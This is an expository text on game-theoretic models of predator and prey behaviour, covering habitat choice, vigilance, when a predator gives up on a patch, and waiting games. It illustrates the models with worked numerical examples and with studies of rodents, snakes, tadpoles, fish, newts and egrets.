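Suppose prey can feed in patch A, where the food is worth 3 to them, or in patch B, where it is worth 1. A predator hunts in one patch at a time, and capture is equally easy in both. Prey in the same patch as the predator lose an expected 10, which is their chance of being caught multiplied by the future reproduction they would lose. The predator gets 1 if it is in the same patch as the prey and 0 otherwise. Each cell gives the prey's payoff, then the predator's.

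| | Predator in A | Predator in B |
|---|---|---|
| **Prey in A** | −7, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Prey in B** | 1, 0 | −9, 1 |

None of the four cells is an equilibrium. If the predator and prey are both in A, the prey does better by moving to B. The predator then does better by following, the prey by returning to A, and the predator by following again. The game has the same structure as matching pennies, except that the prey would rather be safe in A than safe in B.

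The only equilibrium is mixed. If the predator is in A with probability y, the prey expect

- in A: 3 − 10y
- in B: 1 − 10·(1 − y) = 10y − 9

These are equal when 20y = 12, so the predator spends 60 per cent of its time in A. If a share x of the prey feed in A, the predator expects x there and 1 − x in B. It hunts in both patches only if these are equal, so x must be 1/2. Half the prey therefore feed in each patch, although one has three times as much food as the other.

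Prey get −3 on average in either patch. Because this payoff is negative, they would be better off out of the predator's reach, but the game does not include that option.

### Why predators follow food they do not eat

The prey's even split follows from the indifference rule. Their distribution has to make the two patches equally good for the predator, which doesn't eat the prey's food. The predator's distribution has to make the patches equally good for the prey, so A must be more dangerous to offset its better food.

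Let f be the value of the food in a patch, L the prey's expected loss when a predator is there, and c the ease of capture. If L is the same in both patches, the equilibrium is

- share of prey in A: c_B/(c_A + c_B)
- predator's share of time in A: 1/2 + (f_A − f_B)/(2L)

The table below shows what happens when one part of the example changes.

| | Prey in A | Predator's time in A |
|---|---|---|
| **Original game** | 50% | 60% |
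| **Food in A worth 5 instead of 3** | 50% | 70% |
| **Capture twice as easy in A, prey's loss unchanged** | 33% | 60% |
| **Capture twice as easy in A, prey's loss there doubled too** | 33% | 40% |

The third row holds the prey's loss fixed, which is artificial but isolates the effect of the predator's own payoffs. When capture is twice as easy in A, the predator does equally well in both patches only if A holds half as many prey as B. In nature, easier capture would usually increase the prey's loss too, and the predator would then spend less time in A.

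Predators therefore track the prey's food, and prey respond to where they are easy to catch. *Games Played by Predators and Prey* (2009), an encyclopedia entry, describes predators tracking their prey's food as a common outcome of such models. Predators may not divide their time in proportion to the food, however. In the example, patch A has three-quarters of the food but gets only 60 per cent of the predator's time, and it would get 51 per cent if the prey stood to lose 100 instead of 10. The predator's time matches the distribution of food exactly if prey choose the patch with the least danger per unit of food, because the danger in A must then be three times the danger in B.

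All of this holds only if the predator is dangerous enough. If the extra food in A were worth more than the expected loss from predation, prey would feed there whatever the predator did, and the predator would hunt there too. Both choosing A would then be an equilibrium in pure strategies.

The calculation also does not show whether populations would stay at the mixed equilibrium, because the numbers in each patch may cycle around it, as in rock-paper-scissors. The same reasoning applies to time. *From daylight to darkness* (2026) models predators and prey that choose what time of day or night to be active, and finds mixed equilibria that the populations do not always approach.

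### Density, competition, refuges and hunger

Hugie and Dill published an influential version of the game in 1994, with populations of predators and prey instead of single animals. According to *Some crucial consequences of adaptive habitat selection by predators and prey* (Morris, 2004), their main result was that the density of prey in a habitat often depends only on how risky the habitat is. A habitat that produces more food supports more predators but no more prey. A habitat is risky if features such as poor cover or bright light make prey easier to catch, regardless of how many predators are present.

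Hugie and Dill found that this result weakens when predators interfere with one another, as did Andrew Sih in a 1998 model. Suppose that predators in the two-patch game sometimes injure or eat one another, which lowers each predator's payoff by half the share of predators in its patch. With 60 per cent of predators in A, a predator loses 0.3 there and 0.2 in B, so the two patches are equally good for it only if A holds 55 per cent of the prey. Interference keeps some predators from moving to the richer patch, so more prey can feed there.

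Competition among prey affects only the predators' distribution. If crowding halves the value of the food in both patches, the difference in value between the patches falls from 2 to 1. The prey still split evenly, but the predator's time in A falls from 60 to 55 per cent. In each case, the species whose members compete changes its distribution little or not at all, while its opponent's distribution changes more.

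Prey may leave both patches if they have a refuge. Suppose they can also hide in a place with no predators and no food, for a payoff of 0. That is better than the −3 they get by feeding, so they all hide. But the payoff from hiding falls as they grow hungry, and once it drops below −3 they come out again.

*State-dependent habitat selection games between predators and prey* (Alonzo, 2002) models how each animal's choice of patch depends on its energy reserves. When prey maximize their chance of survival, prey and predators that are in no danger of starving spread evenly, however much the patches differ in food. The same result follows in the two-patch game if extra food is worth nothing to a well-fed animal, because f_A − f_B is then zero and the predator has no reason to favour A. When animals are close to starvation, both species shift towards the richer patch. In the two-patch game this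 happens once hunger makes the food more than five times as valuable as before, since the difference between the patches then exceeds the loss of 10.

Alonzo got a different result for animals that maximize reproduction. Extra food always has some value to them, and both predators and prey were more common where there was more food, though less than proportionally. The prediction that prey should ignore food therefore depends on how they benefit from it, and is most likely to hold for well-fed prey whose main problem is staying alive.

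### Snakes, owls and moonlight

*A habitat selection game of interactions between rodents and their predators* (Bouskila, 2001) added a second predator that cannot choose where to hunt. Kangaroo rats in the Mojave Desert feed under bushes or in the open. Sidewinders, small rattlesnakes, can ambush them in either place, but owls, the second predator, catch them only in the open. A snake is more likely to catch a rodent near a bush than in the open.

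Let s_b and s_o be the probabilities that a snake catches a rodent when both are in the bush or both are in the open, and let w be the probability that an owl catches a rodent in the open. If food is equally good in both places, the equilibrium is

- share of rodents in the open: s_b/(s_b + s_o)
- share of snakes in the open: (s_b − w)/(s_b + s_o)

The danger from owls appears only in the formula for where snakes hunt. When owls become more dangerous, snakes move to the bushes until the open is no worse for rodents, relative to the bushes, than it was before, so the rodents stay where they were. If an owl in the open is more dangerous than a snake in the bushes, there is no mixed equilibrium, and rodents and snakes both use only the bushes.

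Moonlight helps owls hunt and helps rodents see snakes. For a dark night, Bouskila set s_b at 0.032, s_o at 0.009 and w at 0.020. The formulas then predict that 78 per cent of the rodents and 29 per cent of the snakes will be in the open. With Bouskila's moonlit-night values of 0.024, 0.00765 and 0.023, respectively, the rodents' share falls only slightly, to 76 per cent, while the snakes' share falls to 3 per cent.

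Field data from the Mojave fit this pattern. Bouskila measured the rodents' feeding by the seeds they left in trays, and located the snakes' ambush sites from their trails in the sand. In summer the rodents fed as much in the open under a full moon as under a new moon, while the snakes kept closer to the bushes. In autumn, when the snakes were inactive, the rodents avoided the open in moonlight. Summer and autumn differ in other ways, so the comparison alone cannot show that snakes were responsible. An enclosure experiment by Burt Kotler and colleagues gives some support to that explanation. Gerbils that had avoided artificial light in earlier trials did not respond to it when snakes were present.

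In 1991, when rodents were unusually abundant, the snakes reacted less to the moon. Bouskila's model reproduces this if each rodent's danger from owls falls when there are more rodents, since the owls then give the snakes less reason to leave the open. Another possibility Bouskila raised, which doesn't involve owls, is that a dense rodent population quickly learns where snakes are lying, so the snakes have to change ambush sites more often and run short of bushes.

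### Dragonfly larvae and tadpoles

In *Predator and prey space use*, Hammond, Luttbeg and Sih (2007) used small tanks to record where tadpoles and their predators, dragonfly larvae, went when each species was alone, and then put the two together. Each tank had two patches with different amounts of the tadpoles' food.

When alone, large tadpoles strongly preferred the richer patch and dragonfly larvae weakly preferred it. When the researchers put them together, the tadpoles spread evenly and the dragonflies' preference became strong. The two-patch game predicts both changes. With small tadpoles, however, both species spread evenly, contrary to the game's prediction for the predators.

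The researchers also compared statistical models of when an animal leaves a patch. The tadpoles were more likely to leave if there were more predators or more competing tadpoles, and the amount of food had little effect. The dragonflies tended to leave patches with little tadpole food and patches with other dragonflies, but the number of tadpoles made hardly any difference.

At the equilibrium, prey are equally common in both patches, so their numbers give a predator no reason to prefer either. Predators that ignore the tadpoles and stay where the tadpoles' food is plentiful could end up distributed as the game predicts, even though the game assumes that predators want to be where the prey are. The experiment shows that the overall pattern can fit a Nash equilibrium, but not that the animals reach it by responding to each other in the expected way.

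In *Dragonfly larvae and tadpole frog space use games in varied light conditions* (Luttbeg, Hammond and Sih, 2009), the same team used Pacific tree frog tadpoles and a larger dragonfly genus, *Anax*, under bright and dim light. Contrary to their expectations, light did not change how dangerous the predators were. More importantly, the dragonflies were not more common in the richer patch and did not make the tadpoles spread out evenly. The tadpoles again tended to leave patches with more predators. The dragonflies were more likely to leave a patch when it held more tadpoles, the opposite of what a predator seeking prey should do.

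Darkness made the dragonflies prefer the richer patch, perhaps because they could no longer see what was there. It also made predators and prey less likely to be in the same patch. A dragonfly switched patches less often when it shared one with the other dragonfly. Luttbeg and colleagues suggested that the risk of being eaten by the other dragonfly influences where dragonflies go, a risk that the simplest models leave out.

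Where predators and prey go may also depend on how the predator hunts. A predator that waits for prey to come close has to anticipate where they will be, and the prey's food is a good guide, whereas one that searches actively can find them directly. Luttbeg, Hammond and colleagues (2020), in *Predator hunting modes and predator–prey space games*, compared two predators of tadpoles, a dragonfly larva that sits still until prey are near and a salamander larva that searches actively. The dragonflies preferred patches with more algae, which the tadpoles eat, even when no tadpoles were present. Tadpoles with dragonflies did not favour those patches. The salamanders showed no preference for algae, and tadpoles with salamanders still favoured the richer patches.

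An earlier conference report on the same three species, *Prey and predator space use* (Luttbeg, Hammond and colleagues, 2013), describes the design in more detail. The arena had four patches, and the researchers recorded every animal's position every 20 minutes for four hours. Salamanders killed more tadpoles than dragonflies did, but dragonflies caused the larger shift away from the best patch, so the tadpoles' response did not simply increase with the number of deaths. The researchers had expected salamanders to give tadpoles less warning, because swallowing tadpoles whole releases less of the chemical that alarms the others.

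These results are less contradictory than they look if the predators' distribution keeps prey out of the richer patch. Suppose that the predator in the two-patch game ignores food and spends half its time in each patch. Prey then get −2 in A and −4 in B, so they should all feed in A. Tadpoles that stay in the richer patch among salamanders are responding well to a predator that doesn't concentrate there, and the game's error is in predicting where the predator will be.

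### Dace that kept following the food

Dupuch's doctoral thesis, *Comportement dynamique des prédateurs et des proies* (2008), co-supervised by Lawrence Dill, tested the claim that prey should respond to how risky a place is and largely ignore how much food it has. Each trial put 50 northern redbelly dace, a small freshwater fish, in a tank with predatory creek chub. The tank was nearly five metres long and had a feeder at each end, one delivering three times as much food as the other. Bundles of straws imitating plant stems provided cover, with fewer straws at one end. A mesh tunnel between the ends let dace through but kept chub out.

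In half of the trials, Dupuch added seven chub after three hours and recorded the fish during the fifth hour. Without chub, food accounted for 68 per cent of the variation in how the dace divided between the two ends, and cover for 2 per cent. With chub, food accounted for 34 per cent and cover for 14 per cent. The dace used the end with less cover less often when chub were present, as the models predict. But they still favoured the end with more food, and the effect of food was not significantly smaller than it was without chub.

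The procedure probably exaggerated the effect of food because it excluded trials in which food mattered less. Dupuch discarded and repeated 6 of the 50 trials without chub because fewer than half of the dace were at the richer end, reasoning that something outside the tank must have frightened them. Dupuch also repeated 12 trials with chub because the dace had not divided as expected before the chub went in. These choices did make the two sets of trials comparable.

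The chub did not follow the food either. They had preferred the richer end when they were alone and could eat the pellets, but in the main trials a mesh kept them away from the feeders, and they may not have been able to tell which end was richer. Prey that face an evenly spread predator have good reason to go where the food is, as with the tadpoles and salamanders.

Many dace avoided the choice between the two ends by staying in the tunnel, where they were safe but had nothing to eat. On average, about 20 per cent fewer dace were at the two ends when chub were present. In the trials with the most chub around the feeders, up to three-quarters of the dace left. A model with only two patches leaves out this response. An observer who looked only at the dace still feeding would conclude that food mattered more to them than danger, although the dace most affected by danger had already gone.

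### Newts in warm water

The patches in the game can differ in temperature instead of food. Temperature matters to animals such as newt larvae, which cannot produce their own body heat and do best in fairly warm water. In a 2009 model by William Mitchell and Michael Angilletta, prey choose between patches of different temperature and predators choose where to look for them. As the predators become more deadly, the prey should divide their time more evenly among the patches, while the predators should concentrate on the warm patches that suit the prey.

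Gvoždík, Černická and Van Damme (2013), in *Predator-Prey Interactions Shape Thermal Patch Use in a Newt Larvae-Dragonfly Nymph Model*, tested this with alpine newts and southern hawker dragonflies. In the laboratory, they put one newt larva in each of eight aquaria, where the water ranged from 13–14 °C at the bottom to 20–25 °C at the top, and then added a dragonfly larva to four of them. Some of the dragonflies had eaten their fill and others had gone without food for a week. The researchers recorded the animals' positions hourly from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. They repeated the test outdoors in 19 larger tanks with ten newts each, and ten of the tanks also held a dragonfly.

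The newts used the warm water less when a dragonfly was present, though outdoors this held only when the warm patch was below 25 °C. The dragonflies, whether hungry or well-fed, spent about as much time in warm water without newts as with them, and their time there was unrelated to how long the newts spent there. Outdoors, hungry dragonflies killed about twice as many newts as well-fed ones did, but in the laboratory newts avoided both equally.

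Only the prey responded, although the model predicts that both species should. Even the prey's response supports the model less than it seems to. The dragonflies spent less time in warm water than the newts did, so the newts were not moving away from where the predator usually was. Gvoždík and colleagues concluded that the newts were probably reacting to a dragonfly being anywhere in the tank. This may still be a good strategy, because newt larvae are easier to catch in warmer water.

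The researchers gave three possible reasons for the dragonflies' behaviour. The warm patch was near the upper limit of dragonflies' preferred temperatures, so they may have been choosing water that suited them. They may have been unable to recognize which water was best for newts, since newts' preferences change with age and season. Or finding prey may matter less to a dragonfly than escaping matters to a newt.

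Evidence from other ponds makes it plausible that dragonfly larvae have poor information about where their prey are. Hammond, Luttbeg and Sih reported preliminary results in which two species of tadpole moved in response to dragonfly larvae, but the larvae did not change their own distribution. In *Space Use of Predatory Larval Dragonflies* (2019), researchers added chemical cues to experimental ponds. Tadpoles avoided places with both the scent of dragonflies and the alarm chemicals of other tadpoles, but dragonflies showed no consistent response to any cue, perhaps because they lack the tadpoles' ability to sense these chemicals.

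### Running for life or for dinner

The life-dinner principle is the idea that escape matters more to prey than capture does to a predator. Dawkins and Krebs named it in *Arms races between and within species* (1979), after a fable by Aesop in which a rabbit outruns a fox because the rabbit is running for its life and the fox only for a meal. Since a caught rabbit leaves no more offspring, while a fox can try again after a failed hunt, they argued that selection should act more strongly on the rabbit and that prey should tend to stay ahead as the two species evolve.

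Unequal stakes change the penalty for being in the wrong patch, but they do not change the equilibrium of the two-patch game, because rescaling the predator's payoffs leaves its best responses the same. If a predator loses little by choosing badly, selection for choosing well is weak, and other influences, such as temperature or the risk of cannibalism, can easily outweigh the difference in prey between patches. The life-dinner principle may therefore explain why predators depart from a Nash equilibrium.

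It may not be a reliable one. McLean, Herberstein and Kokko (2024), in *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey*, pointed out that the cost of losing one encounter does not determine the strength of selection, which also depends on how often encounters happen. They modelled prey that die from predation or other causes, and predators that die from starvation or other causes. They measured selection by how much a small change in the success rate of attacks, p, would lengthen an animal's life in proportion to its present length. Their formulas can be rewritten as

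- selection on prey: (share of prey deaths due to this predator)/p
- selection on predators: (share of predator deaths due to starvation)/p

Selection is stronger on whichever species loses the larger share of its members through these encounters. Suppose there are 100 prey for every predator and each predator kills 10 a year. If predation then accounts for a tenth of all prey deaths and starvation for a quarter of predator deaths, selection is two and a half times as strong on the predator, even though it loses only a meal each time an attack fails.

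McLean and colleagues relate this to the rare-enemy principle, the idea that abundant prey evolve little in response to a predator they seldom meet. Prey usually outnumber their predators, often by a wide margin, so this effect can easily reverse the advantage that the life-dinner principle gives prey. In another model, where both species evolve their running speed, either one could end up ahead.

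Unequal stakes may therefore explain the dragonflies' indifference, depending on what kills newts, tadpoles and dragonfly larvae over their whole lives, which a tank trial lasting a few hours cannot measure. The other explanations are easier to test, for example by giving dragonflies a warm patch well within their preferred range, or by housing them alone so they have no cannibals to avoid.

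## How long should a predator wait, and how watchful should prey be?

A predator that has chosen where to hunt still has to decide when to give up and move on. Biologists first worked this out for food that cannot react, such as seeds in sand. An animal finds the easy seeds first and the rest more and more slowly, until it would do better elsewhere. A mountain lion that hunts mule deer in a patch of forest rarely kills more than one per visit, so it barely reduces their number. The patch still gets worse while the lion is there, because deer that notice it leave or become harder to catch, so the lion can exhaust the patch without eating anything.

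In *The Ecology of Fear*, Brown, Laundré and Gurung (1999) modelled this as a game in which the prey choose how watchful to be and the predator chooses how long to stay. They had the mountain lions and deer of southern Idaho in mind. They argued that large carnivores may affect their prey more by frightening them than by killing them, so predators may matter even where they kill few prey. In the Negev Desert, for example, the danger from predators strongly influences where crested porcupines feed, and as a result predators kill almost none of them.

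### The best level of vigilance

Let u be the share of its time that an animal spends looking out for predators, and suppose that it cannot feed while it looks. Let F be the fitness it would gain per unit of time by feeding without a break. Its risk of death is m/(k + bu), where m is how often it encounters predators, k is how hard it is to catch when it never looks up, and b is how much looking helps. Leaving out anything that does not depend on u, its fitness is

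F·(1 − u) − m/(k + bu).

Slightly more vigilance reduces the gain from feeding at the rate F, and reduces the risk at the rate mb/(k + bu)². Vigilance is at its best level when these two rates are equal, which gives

u = √(m/(bF)) − k/b.

If the result is negative, the animal should never look up. If it is more than 1, the animal should do nothing else.

With m = 0.1, k = 1, b = 4 and F = 0.1, the best level of vigilance is 0.25. The animal gives up a quarter of its food and halves its risk, from 0.1 to 0.05. If m doubles, the best level rises to about 0.46 and the risk rises only to 0.07. Twice as many predators would kill only about 1.4 times as many prey, because more watchful prey would be harder to catch.

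Prey should be most vigilant when vigilance is moderately effective. In this example, an animal should not look up at all if b is 1, because looking up helps too little. If b is 100, it should look up only 9 per cent of the time, because a few glances are enough.

Animals should also be less watchful when food is worth more to them. Doubling F lowers the best level of vigilance from 0.25 to 0.10. Brown and colleagues wrote that vigilance increases with the efficiency with which prey turn food into offspring, but their fitness function implies the opposite, since greater efficiency makes feeding more valuable. In a companion model in *Vigilance, patch use and habitat selection* (Brown, 1999), vigilance falls as the value of energy rises, as it does in the derivation here.

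### When to give up on wary prey

A deer's danger depends on whether a lion is in its patch. Suppose a lion is there a tenth of the time, m is 1 when it is there and 0 otherwise, and the other numbers stay the same. The table compares deer that always know where the lion is with deer that know only how often it is there.

| | Vigilance with lion present | Vigilance with lion absent | Time spent feeding | Average risk |
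|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Deer know where the lion is** | 100% | 0% | 90% | 0.02 |
| **Deer know only the average danger** | 25% | 25% | 75% | 0.05 |

The uninformed deer are too watchful when they are alone and not watchful enough when the lion is near, so they eat less and die more often.

The two kinds of deer also respond differently to crowding, which affects the stability of the two populations. Informed deer become more watchful as their numbers grow, because each has less food to lose by looking up. Uninformed deer become less watchful, because a lion is less likely to be in any one deer's patch.

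In both cases, a deer is as easy to catch an hour into the lion's visit as a minute into it, so the lion should stay until it makes a kill. The lion's decision is harder if the deer become aware of it gradually. Brown and colleagues assumed that such prey start with a background level of apprehension and grow more apprehensive the longer a predator stays. Prey whose background level is too high miss food when no predator is there, while those whose level is too low are easy to catch when one arrives.

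The predator should leave when its chance of a kill in the next few minutes falls to its average over the whole hunt, including the time spent travelling between patches. Ecologists call this rule the marginal value theorem. Suppose that a lion has a 10 per cent chance of a kill in its first ten minutes in a patch, 6 per cent in the next ten and 3 per cent in the ten after that, and that it takes 20 minutes to reach another patch. Ignoring the time it spends eating, its average chance of a kill per ten minutes is

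- 3.3 per cent if it gives up after 10 minutes
- 3.9 per cent if it gives up after 20 minutes
- 3.8 per cent if it gives up after 30 minutes

It should therefore leave after 20 minutes. If the next patch were only five minutes away, it should leave after 10.

Brown and colleagues say in their text that a predator should stay longer with prey that are wary from the start, but in the caption to one of their graphs they say it should leave sooner. Both can be right, depending on whether prey are wary in one patch or everywhere. If the deer in just one patch are twice as hard to catch as usual, the lion should leave that patch after 10 minutes, because it can expect better elsewhere. But if deer everywhere are already so wary that the lion's presence changes little, its chances of a catch in successive ten-minute periods might be 4, 3.5, 3, 2.5 and 2 per cent. The lion should then stay for 40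 minutes, since no other patch is better and this one is getting worse only slowly.

The model also suggests a reason for lions to defend territories. Another lion passing through may frighten the deer and spoil the owner's hunting for a while, even if it kills nothing.

### What leftover food can measure

Biologists often measure an animal's fear by its giving-up density, the amount of food left in a patch when the animal leaves. An animal should keep feeding as long as its harvest makes up for the energy it uses, the value of what it could be doing elsewhere, and the danger.

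Suppose a rodent finds 5 per cent of the remaining seeds in a tray each minute, and the energy it uses and the opportunities it misses are together worth one seed a minute. In a safe place, it should stop when 20 seeds are left. If danger in the open is worth another seed a minute, it should stop there when 40 are left. *Hazardous duty pay and the foraging cost of predation*, a review, likens the extra harvest that animals require in dangerous places to the bonus people get for dangerous work. *Meta-analysis of foraging and predation risk trade-offs in terrestrial systems*, which pooled giving-up density experiments, found that land animals put much less effort into feeding when the risk was higher.

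The method measures danger only if the other factors that affect foraging are equal. *Effect of an Invasive Plant and Moonlight on Rodent Foraging Behavior*, a study of coastal dunes, therefore used the same sunflower seeds and the same sand at every feeding station. It also argued that wild seeds were too scarce at that season to make much difference. *A practical guide to avoid giving up on giving-up densities* (Bedoya-Perez, Carthey and colleagues, 2013) notes problems that researchers recognized from the start, including the artificial patches, the choice of food and the possibility that several animals visit the same tray. Cameras can help with the last problem. *Shrub cover homogenizes small mammals' activity and perceived predation risk*, a study in the savannas of Eswatini, used video to find out which species were using its trays.

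An animal can respond to danger by watching more closely or by leaving earlier, and even a perfect count of the leftover seeds cannot distinguish the two. A rodent that stops often to look around may find only 2.5 per cent of the remaining seeds each minute, so it would leave 40 seeds even if it quit at the same harvest rate as the rodent in the safe place. To separate vigilance from early departure, Brown proposed comparing both how fast animals harvest at a given density of food and the harvest rate at which they quit.

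Leftover food can also be a misleading measure of how deadly a predator is when the predator can respond to its prey. In *Ecology of fear*, Brown, Kotler and Bouskila (2001) modelled gerbils that feed at night on seeds the wind replenishes each afternoon, and the owls that hunt them. At first all the gerbils and owls are active. As seeds run low, just enough gerbils feed to make hunting worthwhile for the owls, and fewer and fewer owls hunt. Activity stops when seeds are so scarce that feeding would not be worthwhile even without owls. If the night is long enough to reach that point, the same amount of seed is left however deadly the owls are. Comparing trays in safe and dangerous places on the same night avoids this problem, but comparing whole areas by the seeds left in the morning may not.

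### Waiting for prey to come out of hiding

Some prey hide in a shell or burrow, where they are safe but cannot tell whether the predator is still outside. The prey must decide when to come out, and the predator when to leave. As in the war of attrition, fixed waits cannot be an equilibrium, because each player would gain by waiting slightly longer than the other.

In *The waiting game*, Hugie (2003) calculated the evolutionarily stable waits numerically. Most predators leave soon and a few stay much longer, roughly as if they gave up at a constant rate. The prey's waits vary more, with a long tail of very late emergences. The two sets of waits hardly overlap, and the predator rarely outwaits the prey. A test of the model therefore needs the whole spread of waiting times as well as the averages.

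Fiddler crabs, which retreat into burrows when a bird approaches, are a natural example of prey in a waiting game. In *A waiting game between the black-bellied plover and its fiddler crab prey*, Hugie (2004) found that both the crabs' and the plovers' waits varied unpredictably in the field. How long a crab hides also depends on what it saw before hiding. In *Hiding behaviour in fiddler crabs*, crabs hid for longer when an imitation predator first appeared half a metre away than when it first appeared two and a half metres away.

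A similar game arises when the predator is the one hiding. Beauchamp and Ruxton (2012), in *Changes in antipredator vigilance over time caused by a war of attrition*, simulated prey that arrive at a feeding place where a predator may be waiting in ambush. At the stable outcome, the predator attacks early, and the prey are very watchful at first and relax later. The exact timing of both the attack and the relaxation is unpredictable. A single best level of vigilance, like the 0.25 above, leaves out this change.

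### Egrets and goldfish

A team at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev in Israel has studied both sides of such a game since 2010, using little egrets, which are small white herons, and common goldfish. In the first experiment, Katz, Abramsky and colleagues (*Playing the waiting game*, 2010) put wild-caught egrets in round enclosures seven metres across. Each enclosure had three pools about a metre and a half wide, with 15 goldfish in each pool. The fish could hide under a cover, where there was no food, or feed in the open, where an egret could catch them. Only the egret could move between the pools. Each day the researchers replaced the fish it had eaten.

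The fish spent 65.4 per cent of their time in the open when no egret was present and 2.09 per cent when one was. After an egret's visit they stayed hidden for 20.31 minutes on average. Katz and colleagues predicted that an egret should return just as the fish come out again, because if it returns sooner the fish are still hidden, and if it returns later it misses part of the time when they are exposed. The egrets returned after 21.09 minutes on average, which was not significantly different from the fish's hiding time or from 18.6 minutes, the return time at which egrets caught the most fish.

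In *Optimal foraging of Little Egrets and their prey in a foraging game* (2012), the three pools held 10, 15 and 20 fish. The egrets spent more time at the pools with more fish and returned to them sooner. They caught the most fish by dividing their time according to the matching rule, here in the ratio 2:3:4. The fish spent less time in the open when the egrets visited more often. When every pool held 15 fish, the fish were in the open 9 per cent of the time. That figure includes periods when the egret was anywhere in the enclosure, which may be why it is higher than in the first experiment.

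Katz, Abramsky and colleagues (2014), in *A predator–prey foraging game*, then compared enclosures with 15 fish in every pool to enclosures with 25. The fish hid more in the smaller groups, where each was in greater danger, and ate less as a result. The egrets' visits were 35 per cent longer with 25 fish per pool, contrary to the simplest form of the marginal value theorem, in which a predator should leave sooner when other patches are richer. The longer visits nevertheless gave the egrets the best rate of capture. Fish in larger groups may have taken longer to become hard to catch, in which case a longer visit can be the best response.

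In some trials, the team also covered one or two of the three pools. *A predator–prey behavioural game* (Katz, Abramsky and colleagues, 2014) reports that egrets caught the same number of fish per pool per day whether they had one, two or three pools. An egret with one pool therefore caught only a third as many fish as an egret with three, although both had six hours to hunt. This would be expected if frightened fish limit the catch. The same pattern would appear if an egret ate nearly every fish in a pool, but the fish did spend less time in the open when the egret spent longer at their pool.

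Even with a single pool, where the egret had nowhere else to hunt, goldfish sometimes came out, and the egret killed some of them. *Comparing the non-lethal and lethal effects of predation risk* (2016) describes fish "peeping", or putting at least their heads out from under the cover. The researchers assumed that the fish were checking their surroundings. If so, the goldfish fall between the two kinds of deer in the table, because they can find out where the predator is but only by taking a risk. They peeped less when there were fewer pools, which made the egret a greater danger.

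In *Influence of manipulated risk of predation in a predator–prey foraging game*, Vijayan, Mitchell and colleagues (2018) gave the three pools covers of different sizes. They expected fish with small covers to be the most cautious, but these fish were the most active, even though more of them died. The egrets spent about the same amount of time at each pool, but they timed their returns to each one to match how long its fish stayed hidden.

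The fish may have been making a mistake, or small covers may have protected them so poorly that hiding was hardly worth the lost food. The formula for vigilance allows for the second explanation, since an animal should give up little food for a poor defence. To decide between the two, we would need to know how much safer a fish was under each cover than in the open.

In *How does the presence of a conspecific individual change the behavioral game*, Vardi, Abramsky and colleagues compared single egrets with male-female pairs. When two egrets were present, the fish spent much less time in the open and each egret was less successful. The paired egrets made shorter, more frequent visits to the pools, spent more time hunting overall, and concentrated more on fish that were peeping or under cover. Their capture rate within a pool matched their long-term rate across all the pools, as the marginal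 value theorem requires. The results also support the idea that a second predator can make hunting less successful by frightening prey.

Wild egrets may face the same problem. Erwin, in *Foraging decisions, patch use, and seasonality in egrets*, observed that some snowy and great egrets returned to places where egrets had recently fed, usually with more success the second time. This makes sense if the prey had hidden and then come out again, but would be surprising if the first visit had used up the food.

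### Does the match show an equilibrium?

The close match between 20.31 and 21.09 minutes shows that the egrets were responding well to the fish. It is weaker evidence that the fish were responding as well as they could to the egrets, which a Nash equilibrium also requires. If every egret returned after exactly 21 minutes and every fish came out after exactly 20, a fish would do better to come out after five minutes, feed for 15, and hide again before the egret returned. The egret would then gain by returning earlier. Matching fixed times are therefore not an equilibrium, although variable times with similar averages could be.

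Wild hawks may move unpredictably to keep their prey from becoming too wary. Kenyon College's *Predator/prey relationships* summarizes research in which hawks of the genus *Accipiter* moved unpredictably around their home ranges and did not concentrate on bird feeders, where small birds gather. The researcher suggests this explanation, but feeders could also be less rewarding for hawks than they seem.

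An egret that went round the three pools, spending about ten minutes at each, would also return after about 20 minutes. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because in the experiment with different covers the egrets' return times varied with the hiding times in each pool. Differences between individual egrets are also evidence against it. Katz, Abramsky and colleagues (2012), in *Behavioral games between predators and prey*, reported that the egrets that adjusted their timing to the number and wariness of the fish caught the most. But this means that some egrets adjusted less well than others and could have done better by changing.

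Egrets can clearly learn in these pools. Vijayan, Tov Elem and colleagues (2019) describe one that lured goldfish out by dipping its beak in the water, making ripples like those from the food pellets dropped by a mechanical feeder. The fish had less opportunity to learn, at least in the first experiment, because the replacements for eaten fish had no experience of the egret.

Goldfish quickly change their behaviour with experience. In *Fish experienced with predation take fewer risks and enhance foraging success*, Balaban-Feld, Vijayan and colleagues (2025) compared groups that had met an egret, groups that had not, and mixed groups. The experienced fish had met the predator only the day before, according to *Data for fish foraging and anti-predator escape behavior* (2025), which covers 21 days of tests. Groups of only experienced fish spent the least time in the open and ate the least, while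 groups with no experience lost the most fish. In mixed groups, the inexperienced fish did not copy the others' caution, and the egrets caught more of them. A pool that receives new fish every day may therefore never settle into the behaviour that experienced fish would show.

The egrets' learning is compatible with equilibrium, since Nash's mass-action argument relies on players finding out from experience which options work best. But the evidence for a best response comes mostly from one side. The fish usually changed their behaviour in a sensible direction, hiding more when visits were more frequent or when there were two egrets. To show that they also hid for the right length of time, researchers would have to measure the food a fish gains by coming out earlier and the extra risk of death on the same scale. They could estimate the egrets' best return time more easily, by counting captures.

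The fish and egrets might also keep adjusting to each other without settling. Garay, Cressman and colleagues (2014) cite the egret experiments in *Optimal Forager Against Ideal Free Distributed Prey* as evidence that predators and prey can both change their behaviour at once. In their model of a predator hunting in two types of patch, any stable outcome of simultaneous adjustment is a Nash equilibrium. Some Nash equilibria are unstable, however, and the behaviour of both sides can then cycle indefinitely. Average waits over a whole experiment could look much the same whether the animals settle or cycle. A record of how each egret's return times changed after the fish hid for longer or shorter periods would help to distinguish the two.

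## When do predators chase or ambush, and prey flee or freeze?

A predator that has found its prey can rush at it or stay still until it comes closer, and the prey can run or stay still. An egret and a goldfish may wait for each other for 20 minutes, although an attack takes only seconds. If a predator or prey animal always does the same thing, its opponent can respond more easily.

### Why predictable prey are easier to catch

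Suppose a lizard can run into brush or across open ground, and a hawk must aim for one side before it sees where the lizard goes. The table shows the hawk's chance of a catch.

| | Hawk aims for the brush | Hawk aims for the open ground |
|---|---|---|
| **Lizard runs to the brush** | 40% | 0% |
| **Lizard runs across the open** | 0% | 80% |

The brush is safer, but if the lizard always ran there, a hawk that knew this would catch it 40 per cent of the time. At equilibrium, the lizard chooses unpredictably but runs to the brush two-thirds of the time. The hawk then succeeds in about 27 per cent of attacks whether it aims for the brush (2/3 of 40 per cent) or the other direction (1/3 of 80 per cent). The hawk also aims for the brush two-thirds of the time, which makes both directions equally dangerous for the lizard.

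The lizard gains by mixing its escape routes only because the hawk must commit before seeing which way the lizard runs. If the hawk could see this and adjust in time, the lizard should always run to the brush.

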